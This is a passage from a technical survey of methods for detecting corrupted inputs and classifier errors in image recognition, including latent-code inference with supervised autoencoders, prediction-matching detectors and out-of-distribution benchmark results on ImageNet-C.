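All the detectors described so far feed the damaged image into a neural network, so the damage alters the code or the features before scoring begins. *Classification and Uncertainty Quantification of Corrupted Data Using Supervised Autoencoders* (Joppich, Dorn and colleagues, 2022) instead searches for the latent code of a clean image that would look like the received image if it suffered the same damage. The search gives a label, a restored image and two measures of uncertainty. The 2021 preprint on semi-supervised autoencoders, mentioned earlier among the latent scores, is a first version of this work.

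### A latent code that contains the label

The method starts with a *supervised autoencoder*. Its encoder f produces a code h = f(x) that has to predict the image's class as well as let the decoder g rebuild the image. Joppich and colleagues used MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Both have ten classes, and the code has ten values, which serve as the logits of the ten classes. Training on clean images minimizes

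L = L_image(g(f(x)), x) + L_class(softmax(f(x)), y)

where y is the correct label. L_image penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. L_class is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1.

Ten values can serve both purposes because the predicted label depends only on which value is largest. The encoder can use the values' exact sizes to record the slant or thickness of a stroke. On clean test images, the encoder correctly labeled 98.6% of the digits and 89.4% of the clothing pictures.

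After training, Joppich and colleagues freeze the decoder. They encode 12,000 other clean images and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σₕ of all the codes, plus a mean and covariance for each class.

### The corruption model

The received image d is modelled as

d = mCg(h) + n

The damage happens in this order:

1. The decoder turns the code h into a clean image g(h).
2. C blurs this image.
3. The mask m sets the covered pixels to 0.
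4. The noise n adds an independent, normally distributed value to every pixel.

For example, the blurred bar from the section on pixel error is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). If a mask covers its second pixel, the image before noise is added is (0.25, 0, 0.25, 0).

Many codes could have produced the same d, some more plausibly than others. Bayes' rule gives each code a *posterior* probability, which combines how well the code explains the image with how common such codes are among clean images. Its negative logarithm is

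−ln P(h | d) = ½ (d − mCg(h))ᵀ Σₙ⁻¹ (d − mCg(h)) + ½ (h − μ)ᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ (h − μ) + constant

where Σₙ is the covariance of the noise. The first term measures the data fit. If the noise has the same variance σ² at every pixel, this term is a squared reconstruction error divided by 2σ², except that it compares the received image with a damaged version of the reconstruction. Covered pixels have no influence on the choice of code, because the model predicts 0 there for every code. The second term comes from the prior and equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the code and the average clean code.

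Denouden and colleagues' hybrid score uses almost the same two terms, but it evaluates them at the code that the encoder returns, with weights fixed in advance. The search here is for codes that make the sum small. The noise level sets the balance between the terms, so the data fit counts for less relative to the prior when the image is noisier.

The prior is a single bell curve, so it gives high probability to the empty space between the ten class clusters, the same weakness the Mahalanobis distance has on ordinary codes. *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (Hosseini and Huang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the error in the posterior is at most a constant times the error in the prior. The constant can be very large when the received image is improbable under the prior, so the theorem is least helpful for the most unusual images.

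### How the samples are drawn

The decoder is nonlinear, so there is no formula for the average or the spread of the posterior. Joppich and colleagues approximate it with a method that Knollmüller and Enßlin (2019) introduced in *Metric Gaussian Variational Inference*. The method fits a bell curve to the posterior in five steps:

1. Start from a guess at the code.
2. Calculate how much each small change in the code would alter the predicted damaged image. If a change would alter the image by much more than the noise does, the image determines that direction of the code well, and the bell curve should be narrow there. If a change would be invisible, the curve keeps the width of the prior. With J as the matrix of these sensitivities, the covariance of the curve is (JᵀΣₙ⁻¹J + Σₕ⁻¹)⁻¹.
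3. Draw random offsets from a bell curve with this covariance and add them to the guess. Each offset can also be used with its sign reversed, which makes the averages more stable.
4. Keep the offsets fixed and move the whole group of samples to where the average of −ln P(h | d) over the group is lowest.
5. Repeat from step 2 at the new centre until the centre stops moving.

The output is a set of codes that could plausibly have produced the image. Moving a group of codes is safer than searching for the single most probable one, which can sit on a narrow, unrepresentative peak in probability.

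Knollmüller and Enßlin designed the method for very large problems and applied it to one with more than a million unknowns, where the covariance matrix would have been too large to store. With ten latent values, the full matrix has only 55 distinct entries, so avoiding storing it hardly matters. A weakness that does matter here is that a single bell curve cannot represent two separate explanations. If a patch hides the top of a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the samples may all gather around one of the two, making the result look more certain than the image justifies.

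### An example with one latent value

If the decoder is linear and the noise is normally distributed, the bell curve is exact and can be worked out by hand. Suppose the code is a single number h, and the image is a single pixel g(h) = 2h, measured relative to average brightness. Two classes, A and B, have average codes of −0.8 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. If both classes are equally common, the codes overall have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which are the mean and variance of the prior.

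Let a be the factor by which the code is multiplied to predict the received pixel, so that d = ah + n. Without blur or a mask, a = 2. If blur halves the pixel's contrast, a = 1, and if something covers the pixel, a = 0. The posterior then has

variance = 1 / (1 + a²/σ²)

mean = (ad/σ²) × variance

With σ² = 0.25 and d = 1.7, the variance is 1/17 and the mean is 13.6/17 = 0.80. The table gives the results for other kinds of damage. The last column uses two samples, one standard deviation above the mean and one below, and averages their Mahalanobis distances from the nearer class.

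| Damage | Pixel d | Inferred code | Spread | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise (σ² = 0.25) | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Light noise, ambiguous pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.33 |
| Light noise and blur | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Heavy noise (σ² = 4) | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Covered | any | 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 |

An ordinary encoder that halves the pixel value would map the blurred pixel to a code of 0.5. The inference accounts for the blur and recovers 0.80.

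### Two kinds of uncertainty

The last two columns correspond to the two uncertainties that Joppich and colleagues calculate. The *reconstruction uncertainty* is the standard deviation of the sampled codes. The *model uncertainty* is the average Mahalanobis distance from the samples to the nearest class, using that class's mean and covariance.

In experiments by Joppich and colleagues, both the reconstruction uncertainty and the model uncertainty rose as the damage got worse. The reconstruction uncertainty was about the same for right and wrong answers, but the model uncertainty was consistently higher for wrong ones, so they describe it as a statistical "lie detector".

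The one-pixel example suggests why, since its formula for the variance contains the blur, the mask and the noise level, but not d. The clear pixel and the ambiguous one in the first two rows both have a spread of 0.24, although a label for the ambiguous pixel would be a guess, so only the distance distinguishes them. With a nonlinear decoder, the spread can vary from image to image because the sensitivities J depend on the code, but in the experiments this variation evidently carried little information about mistakes.

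The same formula shows that the reconstruction uncertainty cannot detect corruption, because it rises with the damage only when the operator has entered that damage into the model. In the example, an operator who assumes light noise gets a spread of 0.24 however noisy the pixel really is.

Model uncertainty probably rises with damage because the prior is a single bell curve. When the image contains little information, the samples spread over the whole prior, including the space between the classes. Codes in that space are far from every class and are the most likely to be mislabeled.

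### Results on noise, masks and blur

Joppich and colleagues compared two ways of labelling damaged test images. The baseline was the autoencoder's own encoder, applied directly to the damaged image. The alternative was to infer the clean code and read the label from it. They used 1,000 test images for each level of damage in three experiments:

- **Noise** ranged from almost invisible to far stronger than the image itself.
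- **Masks** set rows and columns of pixels to 0 from the edges inwards, until nothing was left. The images also had a constant level of noise.
- **Blur** averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a window of 7 × 7 pixels, again with constant noise.

Inference improved accuracy substantially, especially at high levels of damage. The improvement was largest for blur, which ruined the encoder's labels but only slightly affected the inferred ones. The results on clothing were mostly similar, though accuracy was lower overall. Over one range of mask sizes, accuracy on clothing stopped falling as the mask grew. Joppich and colleagues suggest that the newly hidden pixels contained little information, because T-shirts, pullovers, dresses and coats all look alike there.

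At very low noise levels, the encoder did better than the search, probably because ten values cannot describe a digit exactly and the corruption model has no term for the decoder's own errors. When the assumed noise is very small, the search gives these errors a lot of weight and may distort the code to reduce them.

The comparison favours inference, because the model received the exact blur, mask and noise level, while the encoder received only the image. An encoder trained on damaged digits, or one that first sharpened the image using the known blur, would have been a stronger baseline. The blur test is also milder than its range of settings suggests. At the strongest setting, the corners of the 7 × 7 window already have 91% of the centre's weight, so a higher setting would blur the image only slightly more.

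### Detecting wrong answers

Joppich and colleagues then tested whether the model uncertainty can identify the wrong labels on noisy digits, and compared it with two other methods. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs a classifier many times with different units switched off at random, and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. *Evidential deep learning* trains a classifier to output an amount of evidence for each class, and treats a small total as uncertainty.

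The AUC here measures how well the uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones. Latent inference had the highest AUC of the three methods at noise levels of 0.1 (0.904) and 0.5 (0.881). At 1.0, where the standard deviation of the noise equals the whole range from black to white, evidential learning had the highest AUC (0.885), followed by latent inference (0.828) and Monte Carlo dropout.

The AUC of 0.885 is misleading because at that noise level the evidential classifier labelled only 8.9% of the digits correctly, when guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. Out of 1,000 digits, 89 would have the right label and 911 the wrong one. If the uncertainties of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that kept 80% of the right answers would also keep about 20% of the wrong ones. The operator would accept 71 right labels and about 179 wrong ones, so more than two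 thirds of the accepted labels would be wrong. The small number of right answers also makes the AUC less precise.

This test scored each method on how well it detected its own mistakes, so a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong can still have a high AUC if its few right answers are easy to distinguish from the wrong ones. Joppich and colleagues conclude that evidential learning overestimates uncertainty, which keeps its AUC high under heavy noise while its accuracy falls sharply.

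*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) contains a milder example, in which AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates damaged digits from the originals. With a patch of 6 × 6 pixels over the centre of each digit, one classifier had an accuracy of 71.5% and an AUROC of 0.756. Another had a higher AUROC (0.794) but a lower accuracy (69.1%), so someone choosing by AUROC alone would pick the less accurate classifier.

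### What the operator has to know

The method needs no damaged images for training, but it needs the mask, the blur and the noise covariance for every image. Joppich and colleagues suggest deriving the blur from the camera's design, finding the mask with a separate algorithm that detects obstructions, and estimating the noise from the image. The inference can therefore account for mud on the lens only after something else has detected it.

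A wrong model can produce a wrong answer with too little uncertainty. If the operator in the one-pixel example omits the blur, the inferred code for d = 1.0 is 0.47 instead of 0.80, and its spread is 0.24 instead of 0.45.

An operator could check the assumed noise level using the residuals of the best reconstruction. For a digit with 784 pixels, the squared residuals divided by the assumed variance σ² should add up to about 784, with a standard deviation of about 40. If the real noise variance is 20% higher than assumed, the sum will be about 940, which is easy to notice. Decoder errors also raise the sum, so the operator would have to find its normal range by deliberately corrupting clean images. This check would use reconstruction error to detect any damage that the model leaves out, though the noise could still hide mild blur.

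Each image also needs its own optimization, which makes the method slower than Monte Carlo dropout and evidential learning. More importantly, the method was tested only on small greyscale images from ten classes, all of them in the training data. The decoder can only produce images like those it was trained on, so the search would match an unfamiliar object to a damaged digit. It is unclear whether the model uncertainty would reveal this. Photographs would need far more than ten latent values and a much more powerful image generator as the decoder.

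### When the corruption is unknown

Later work treats the corruption as one more unknown. If φ stands for its parameters, such as the width of a blur, the posterior covers the image and the corruption together:

P(x, φ | d) ∝ P(d | x, φ) P(x) P(φ)

*PRISM* (2025) explains that direct sampling from this distribution is difficult because x and φ are strongly coupled. A soft edge in a photograph, for instance, may be a sharp edge that the camera blurred or a soft shadow in focus. *PRISM* introduces extra variables that separate the data fit from the priors. *Blind Image Restoration via Fast Diffusion Inversion* (Chihaoui, Lemkhenter and Favaro, 2024) instead looks for one best combination by adjusting the corruption parameters together with the random noise from which a diffusion model generates the restored image. This gives a single answer without an estimate of the reconstruction uncertainty.

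*MimicGAN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2019) recovers clean images without assuming a particular type of corruption. It uses an image generator and a small second network that imitates the corruption, and it alternates between two steps. The first step adjusts the small network so that it turns the current clean estimates into the received images. The second adjusts the generator's latent codes to fit the received images better. Searching for codes while ignoring the corruption is equivalent to fixing the small network so that it changes nothing, and this gave much worse results in all the paper's applications.

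The method needs several images with the same kind of damage, though two are sometimes enough, so it suits a camera with a dirty lens better than a single bad photograph. It can also imitate only the kinds of damage that its layers can express. Anirudh and colleagues included layers for shifts and rotations, for blur and colour changes, and for masks. A natural score for corruption would be how much the trained network changes its input. The risk is that a flexible network also models real differences between the images and the training data as corruption.

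Vadeboncoeur, Girolami and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Autoencoder Priors for Bayesian Inversion*, come closest to extending Joppich's approach, although they work with physical measurements instead of photographs. They train an autoencoder on complete heat patterns across rectangular plates. They then infer the latent code of a whole pattern from ten noisy sensor readings and, in one experiment, infer the noise level too. Their sampler draws many codes from the prior, decodes each one, simulates the sensor readings and keeps the codes whose simulated readings are closest to the real ones.

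| | Noise known | Noise unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the heat pattern | 0.0158 | 0.0209 |
| True heat values within two standard deviations | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| True noise levels within two standard deviations | – | 69.1% |

For a bell curve, 95.4% of the true values should lie within two standard deviations. The inferred heat patterns came close to this figure even when the noise level was unknown, but the estimated uncertainty in the noise level was much too small. The larger error in the second column may not be due to the missing information, because the typical noise in that experiment was also about twice as strong.

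A prediction took 0.9 seconds with this sampler and 410 seconds with a more accurate one. A network that maps readings directly to heat patterns took 0.003 seconds. The fast sampler depends on having few readings, because with thousands of pixels, almost no random draw would come close to the received image.

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models* (Shangguan and Goyal, 2026) averages over the possible corruptions instead of trying to identify the actual one. The method starts from a known average and spread of the corruption's parameters, and allows a larger mismatch between the reconstruction and the observed image wherever uncertainty about the corruption could explain it. In the one-pixel example, suppose the blur factor has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A clean pixel of 1.6 then gives a prediction of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the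 method adds a variance of 0.16² ≈ 0.026 to the noise variance of 0.25. The added variance depends on the candidate image. In a full-sized image, the method also treats errors as correlated between pixels that a change in the blur would alter together.

On portraits with motion blur, this reduced the squared error by 51% to 92% compared with the same diffusion methods using only the average blur. For Gaussian blur of uncertain width, the reduction was 9% to 20%. Most of the versions they timed took up to three times as long as the original methods, and one took about seven times as long. The operator still has to know the type of damage and how much it varies, for example from a collection of typical motion blurs. Shangguan and Goyal measured the quality of the restored images and the predicted uncertainty, so the effect on a classifier's mistakes is unknown.

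*NAPPure* (2025) connects restoration with classification at a larger scale, using a diffusion model to clean ImageNet photographs before a ResNet-50 classifies them. The test covered blur, a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, geometric distortion and small pixel changes, all chosen by an attacker to cause mistakes. *NAPPure* did 8.19% better than DiffPure, an earlier cleaning method. The test used only 512 photographs, enough to measure an accuracy to within about two percentage points. Deliberate attacks may also have different effects from ordinary rain, grain or camera shake.

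## Flags that track the classifier's mistakes

A detector can be designed to flag every altered image or only those the classifier mislabels. Joppich and colleagues tested their model uncertainty as a way to flag wrong labels, but most scores in earlier sections measure alteration. An autoencoder trained on pixels has no information about which changes affect the classifier's labels.

### Altered images and wrong labels

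Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits, and an autoencoder scores six of them by squared pixel error. Two are clean, two have light noise, and two are partly hidden by a patch as black as the background, which makes them look like a 1. The scores are invented.

| Digit | Reconstruction error | Altered? | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, clean | 9 | no | 7 (right) |
| 4, clean | 12 | no | 4 (right) |
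| 7, light noise | 16 | yes | 7 (right) |
| 4, light noise | 19 | yes | 4 (right) |
| 7, top bar hidden | 5 | yes | 1 (wrong) |
| 4, left half hidden | 6 | yes | 1 (wrong) |

Noise raises the error, as before, and the patch lowers it because the single stroke that remains is easy to rebuild. With a threshold of 15, the detector flags the two noisy digits, which the classifier labels correctly, and accepts the two patched digits, which it mislabels. The detector's AUROC is 0.5 for separating altered digits from clean ones and 0 for separating wrong labels from right ones. Without the patched digits, the AUROC for alteration would be a perfect 1, even though neither flag prevented a mistake.

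*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises research on OOD detection for confusing these aims. Researchers commonly say they want to detect wrong predictions, but then measure how well a detector recognises a shift in the data. On such a test, accepting an undamaged image improves the detector's score even if the classifier mislabels that image. The paper recommends using the classifier's actual failures as the targets whenever there is a particular classifier to protect.

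Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) report in *ImageNet-OOD* that when the task is to detect the classifier's failures, complex detectors once considered the best do about as well as the classifier's highest probability, or worse. Changing the task also changes what counts as a false alarm. In CIFAR-10 experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), every detector separated OOD images much better from clean images the classifier labelled correctly than from those it mislabelled. Some flags on clean images therefore catch real mistakes, although an OOD benchmark counts them as errors.

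### Comparing two predictions

A detector can take the classifier into account by running it on both the image x and the reconstruction x̂. If M(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, the score is the difference between M(x) and M(x̂). A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two lists of probabilities p and q is

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The divergence is 0.01 if it gives the reconstruction 0.85 and 0.15, and 1.15 if it gives the reconstruction 0.2 and 0.8.

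An ordinary autoencoder is poorly suited to this comparison. If it copies the damage accurately, the classifier makes the same mistake twice and the score is low. If its reconstructions are blurry, the classifier may change its answer even for clean images. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, therefore trained an autoencoder specifically to preserve the classifier's predictions:

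1. They train the classifier and freeze its weights.
2. They pass each clean training image x through the autoencoder and run the classifier on both x and x̂.
3. They adjust the autoencoder to minimize KL(M(x), M(x̂)). This loss compares no pixels and needs no labels.
4. For a new image, they use the same divergence as the score.
5. They set the threshold on clean images to give a chosen false-alarm rate.
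6. If the detector flags an image, they replace the classifier's label for x with its label for x̂.

The loss does not compare pixels, so the reconstruction x̂ does not have to resemble the input x, and some reconstructions look like noise to a person. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder compresses 3,072 pixel values to 40 numbers, which only have to preserve what the classifier needs.

The method depends on the autoencoder removing the part of the damage that misleads the classifier. The classifier then makes a mistake on the image x but not on its reconstruction x̂, so its two outputs differ and the score is high. If the damage does not affect the prediction, the outputs should be similar and the score low, as the operator wants.

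The method fails if the harmful part survives in the reconstruction. In the invented example, the 7 with a hidden bar would probably get a low score, because both networks would treat it as an ordinary 1. Mistakes on clean images are also hard to detect, because training rewards the autoencoder for preserving the classifier's predictions, whether right or wrong. Some predictions still change, however. On the MNIST test digits, the classifier was right for 99.28% of the originals and 99.44% of the reconstructions, a net gain of 16 digits in 10,000.

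### Scores on corrupted CIFAR-10 images

Vacanti and Van Looveren also tested the score on CIFAR-10-C, with a ResNet-56 classifier that labels 93.15% of clean images correctly. At each of the five severities, they compared images where the corruption changed the classifier's label from right to wrong (the harmed group) with images where the label stayed the same (the unaffected group). The harmed group's average score was 2.91 to 5.87 times the unaffected group's, depending on severity.

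The average score of the harmed images fell slightly as the damage got worse. Vacanti and Van Looveren explain that the two predictions differ less when the damage is strong. Because this decline was slight while the ratio varied twofold, the unaffected images must account for most of the variation in the ratio. Their scores probably rose with severity, so a threshold set on clean images would flag more of them unnecessarily at high severities.

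A ratio of averages does not show how well a threshold would separate the groups, because scores vary within each group. A statistical test found that the two distributions differed at every severity, but this is weak evidence of good detection. With 5,000 images per group, the test would detect a difference at the 5% level if the shares of images below some score differed by only about three percentage points. An AUROC would have been more informative.

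The groups also do not correspond exactly to right and wrong labels, because an image that the classifier mislabelled in the same way before and after the damage belongs to the unaffected group. The experiment therefore shows that the score responds to mistakes caused by damage, but not that it finds all mistakes. The researchers also did not compare the score with the classifier's highest probability on these images, so the benefit of adding an autoencoder is uncertain.

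### Restoring the right label

Replacing the label of a flagged image helps only if the classifier is more accurate on the reconstruction. Vacanti and Van Looveren measured this for deliberate attacks but not for the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The table shows accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change to the pixels that alters the classifier's label.

| Classifier | Clean images | Attacked images | With pixel-trained autoencoder | With prediction-trained autoencoder |
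|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.2% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 93.2% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% |

Two additions each raised the last figure by about one more percentage point. One sharpened the classifier's probabilities during training, so that 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. The other also compared predictions made from a hidden layer.

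On ResNet-56, accuracy with the pixel-trained autoencoder stayed between 16.1% and 16.6% for every type and strength of attack. This suggests that the classifier could hardly recognise that autoencoder's reconstructions, probably because 40 values are too few to rebuild a sharp photograph. The large gap between the two autoencoders may therefore not come mainly from how well each one removes the attack.

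These results give little reason to expect the method to restore labels on noisy or blurred photographs. An attack makes a small change aimed at one classifier and leaves the original object clearly visible, but severe blur removes information that an autoencoder trained only to preserve predictions cannot recover.

### A detector trained on failures

An engineer who has examples of the classifier's mistakes can train a detector on them directly. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) combined the activations of a classifier's second-to-last layer with its sorted softmax probabilities. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, to tell failures from correctly labelled clean images. Corrupted images counted as failures only if the classifier had mislabelled them.

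On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating misclassified corrupted images from correctly classified clean ones was 0.982, compared with 0.945 for the classifier's highest probability. The two groups differ in corruption as well as correctness, so a detector that recognised only corruption could also do well.

Gorbett and Blanchard also trained a detector to separate correctly labelled corrupted images from mislabelled ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.956, compared with about 0.8 for the classifier's highest class probability in related comparisons. The classifier's features therefore contain much information about its mistakes beyond whether an image is corrupted, and the detector can use that information without reconstructing the image.

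However, this detector needs labelled failures for training, whereas an autoencoder needs only clean images. When Gorbett and Blanchard left corrupted images out of the training set, the AUROC for detecting mislabelled ones fell from 0.998 to 0.952. Leaving out one type of attack lowered the AUROC for that attack even more, from 0.999 to 0.822.

### The dispute over corrupted images

Full-spectrum benchmarks, mentioned in the first section, penalise a detector for flagging a corrupted image of a known class, whereas covariate-shift benchmarks treat the same image as one the detector should flag.

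Suppose a detector scores two clean photographs at 1 and 2, two corrupted photographs of the same classes at 4 and 5, and two photographs of new classes at 3 and 6. If only the clean photographs count as acceptable, the AUROC for detecting new classes is 1. In a full-spectrum test, the corrupted photographs are acceptable too, and the AUROC falls to 0.75 because both score higher than one of the new-class photographs. If the task is instead to detect corrupted photographs among clean ones, the AUROC is again 1.

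Guglielmo and Masana (2026) report results from the first two kinds of test for many detectors on the same ResNet-50 in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Each AUROC below is an average over five sets of new classes. The shifted images in the last column come from variants of ImageNet that include newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C.

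| Detector | Clean images acceptable | Clean and shifted images acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 0.897 | 0.763 |
| RAS | 0.866 | 0.703 |
| ViM | 0.844 | 0.691 |
| Energy score | 0.840 | 0.667 |
| GradNorm | 0.833 | 0.752 |

ASH removes the weaker activations in the second-to-last layer, enlarges the rest and then calculates the energy score. Guglielmo and Masana's method, RAS, ranks the activations by size and replaces each with the typical clean value of the same rank. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient calculated from the classifier's output. The choice of benchmark can change which detector looks better. GradNorm was slightly worse than the energy score when only clean images counted as acceptable, but clearly better in the full-spectrum test.

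ViM is the most relevant of these because it includes a linear reconstruction error. Its AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.459 on a set of new classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet. It therefore tended to score photographs of new classes as more normal than shifted photographs of known ones.

Caetano and colleagues made the opposite choice in 2025 and treated the corrupted photographs as the images to detect. In their test, ASH with a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.847. ASH tends to give damaged photographs suspicious scores, which counts as correct in this test but as an error in a full-spectrum test.

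Detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, show a smaller drop in performance. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) splits ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 unknown ones and adds shifted images to both halves. The AUROC of all nine detectors fell, by between 0.037 and 0.073. MCM, which checks how clearly an image matches one class name, fell from 0.743 to 0.688. The ranking of the detectors hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). The drops may be smaller than those of Guglielmo and Masana's detectors partly because Noda and colleagues shifted the unknown classes too, so a changed appearance no longer indicated a known class.

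A detector can still fail when known and unknown classes shift together. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies image streams in which the same change, such as new weather, affects both groups. Detectors that relied on information about the training distribution fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. The paper's method updates its estimates of both groups as images arrive, so it adapts to the new weather without flagging it.

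Classifiers are useful outdoors only if they can cope with ordinary rain and image noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many applications would benefit more from a classifier that copes with mild shifts than from a detector that flags them. It also points out that engineers design networks and training data to keep predictions stable under such shifts, so using those predictions to detect the shifts conflicts with that goal. This objection applies to scores based on the classifier's output or late features, but not to pixel reconstruction error.

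One argument for flagging damaged images is that no classifier can cope with every kind of damage. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts make an image unfit for the task, and that the system should then discard the prediction. In medical imaging, privacy rules and the difficulty of acquiring scans often make it impractical to collect training images with every artefact. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also aims to detect covariate shifts because they can make a network's results unreliable. Caetano and colleagues add that finding a fault can be useful in itself, such as when inspecting equipment and products.

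Both arguments are sound for some levels of damage, but a fixed label for all corrupted images ignores how damaged each one is. *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* (2021) treats the severities of ImageNet-C as a continuum between in-distribution and OOD images. Training a classifier with corrupted images as OOD examples improved its detection of other OOD images. The paper suggests giving corrupted images intermediate labels to keep the classifier's accuracy as well.

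An operator who cares only about labels can use a clearer rule. If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as an extra human check, a flag is worthwhile when the probability of a wrong label is above 1/20, or 5%. The operator would then flag images with an occlusion that lowers the classifier's accuracy to 60%, but not images with light noise that leaves it 98% accurate. That probability is hard to estimate for a single damaged image.

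An operator who wants to find a dirty lens before it causes mistakes should instead count every altered image as a target. The same system can run two alarms, using reconstruction error to decide when to inspect the camera and an estimate of the classifier's mistakes to decide whether to trust a label.

### Deliberate attacks

*MagNet* (2017) used autoencoders to defend classifiers against adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to cause a wrong label. Its detector rejects images with a large reconstruction error. A second component, the reformer, passes the remaining images through an autoencoder before the classifier labels them. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) explains that an adversarial image can have a low reconstruction error even when the classifier's outputs on the image and its reconstruction differ greatly. MagNet therefore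 also compares these outputs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that MagNet's good results came from tests against attackers who knew the classifier but were unaware of the defence. Even then, MagNet was less effective against an attack that limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated MagNet with attacks that took the detector into account.

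An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for an image that the classifier mislabels but the detector scores as normal. Rain and sensor noise are not chosen to evade the detector, so a high catch rate on natural corruption is not evidence that it can withstand attacks. Gorbett and Blanchard observe that defences against adversarial images are often temporary, and expect that an attack on the features their own detector uses would probably defeat it.

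Vacanti and Van Looveren tested their method against attackers who knew both the classifier and the autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.767 for detecting the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 0.888 to 0.727 for a second attack. Even these figures may be too favourable, because the attackers tried only to make the classifier mislabel the reconstruction. The classifier still labelled more than 90% of the attacked images correctly before reconstruction, so its predictions before and after reconstruction disagreed and the score rose. A more dangerous attack would produce the same wrong label both times, which would bring the score close to zero.

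## How the methods compare on corrupted photographs

Five studies from 2024 to 2026 tested detectors on ImageNet-C or a smaller version of it. DisCoPatch, which does not score images by reconstruction error, had the highest AUROC of the detectors trained only on clean images, at 0.972. A later study measured 0.777 for the same method, so results can differ as much between studies as between detectors.

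### Results side by side

Caetano and colleagues compared DisCoPatch with eight versions of existing detectors on 19 types of corruption (the 15 standard types and the four extra ones). The existing detectors all score the features or logits of a trained classifier. RankFeat, for example, removes the strongest component of a feature map and then calculates the energy score. NNGuide scales the energy score by how similar the image's features are to those of training images. MOODv2 takes its features from BEiTv2, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

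*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) tests about 30 detectors, most of them on features from ViT-B/16. One is PaDiM, which fits a bell curve to the clean features at each position in the image. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares 21 detectors on a ResNet-50. These include Gram, which checks whether features at several layers show their usual correlations, and KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest clean features.

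In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) used 64 × 64 pixel photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Their own detector, CovariateFlow, estimates how likely an image's fine detail is, given its coarse content.

The table compares the main reconstruction methods in these four studies with other detectors. All the tests cover five severity levels. An asterisk marks FPR95 values that follow the opposite convention, meaning the share of clean images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of corrupted ones.

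| Study | Detector | What it reconstructs | Network | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caetano and colleagues, 19 types | DisCoPatch | nothing in use | own discriminator | 0.972 | 0.106 |
| | RankFeat | nothing | ResNetv2-101 | 0.913 | 0.387 |
| | ASH | nothing | ResNet-50 | 0.847 | 0.513 |
| | NNGuide | nothing | RegNet | 0.785 | 0.616 |
| | MOODv2 | nothing | BEiTv2 | 0.705 | 0.739 |
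| Gabetni and colleagues, 15 types | PaDiM | nothing | ViT-B/16 | 0.856 | 0.337* |
| | DisCoPatch | nothing in use | own discriminator | 0.777 | 0.459* |
| | ViM | features (linear) | ViT-B/16 | 0.763 | 0.780* |
| | Diffusion inpainting | hidden parts of the image | diffusion model | 0.737 | 0.747* |
| | Diffusion from many noise levels | noisy pixels | diffusion model | 0.532 | 0.939* |
| | ASH | nothing | ViT-B/16 | 0.501 | 0.964* |
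| *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 15 types | Gram | nothing | ResNet-50 | 0.880 | – |
| | KNN | nothing | ResNet-50 | 0.850 | – |
| | ViM | features (linear) | ResNet-50 | 0.849 | – |
| | ASH | nothing | ResNet-50 | 0.839 | – |
| | RankFeat | nothing | ResNet-50 | 0.619 | – |
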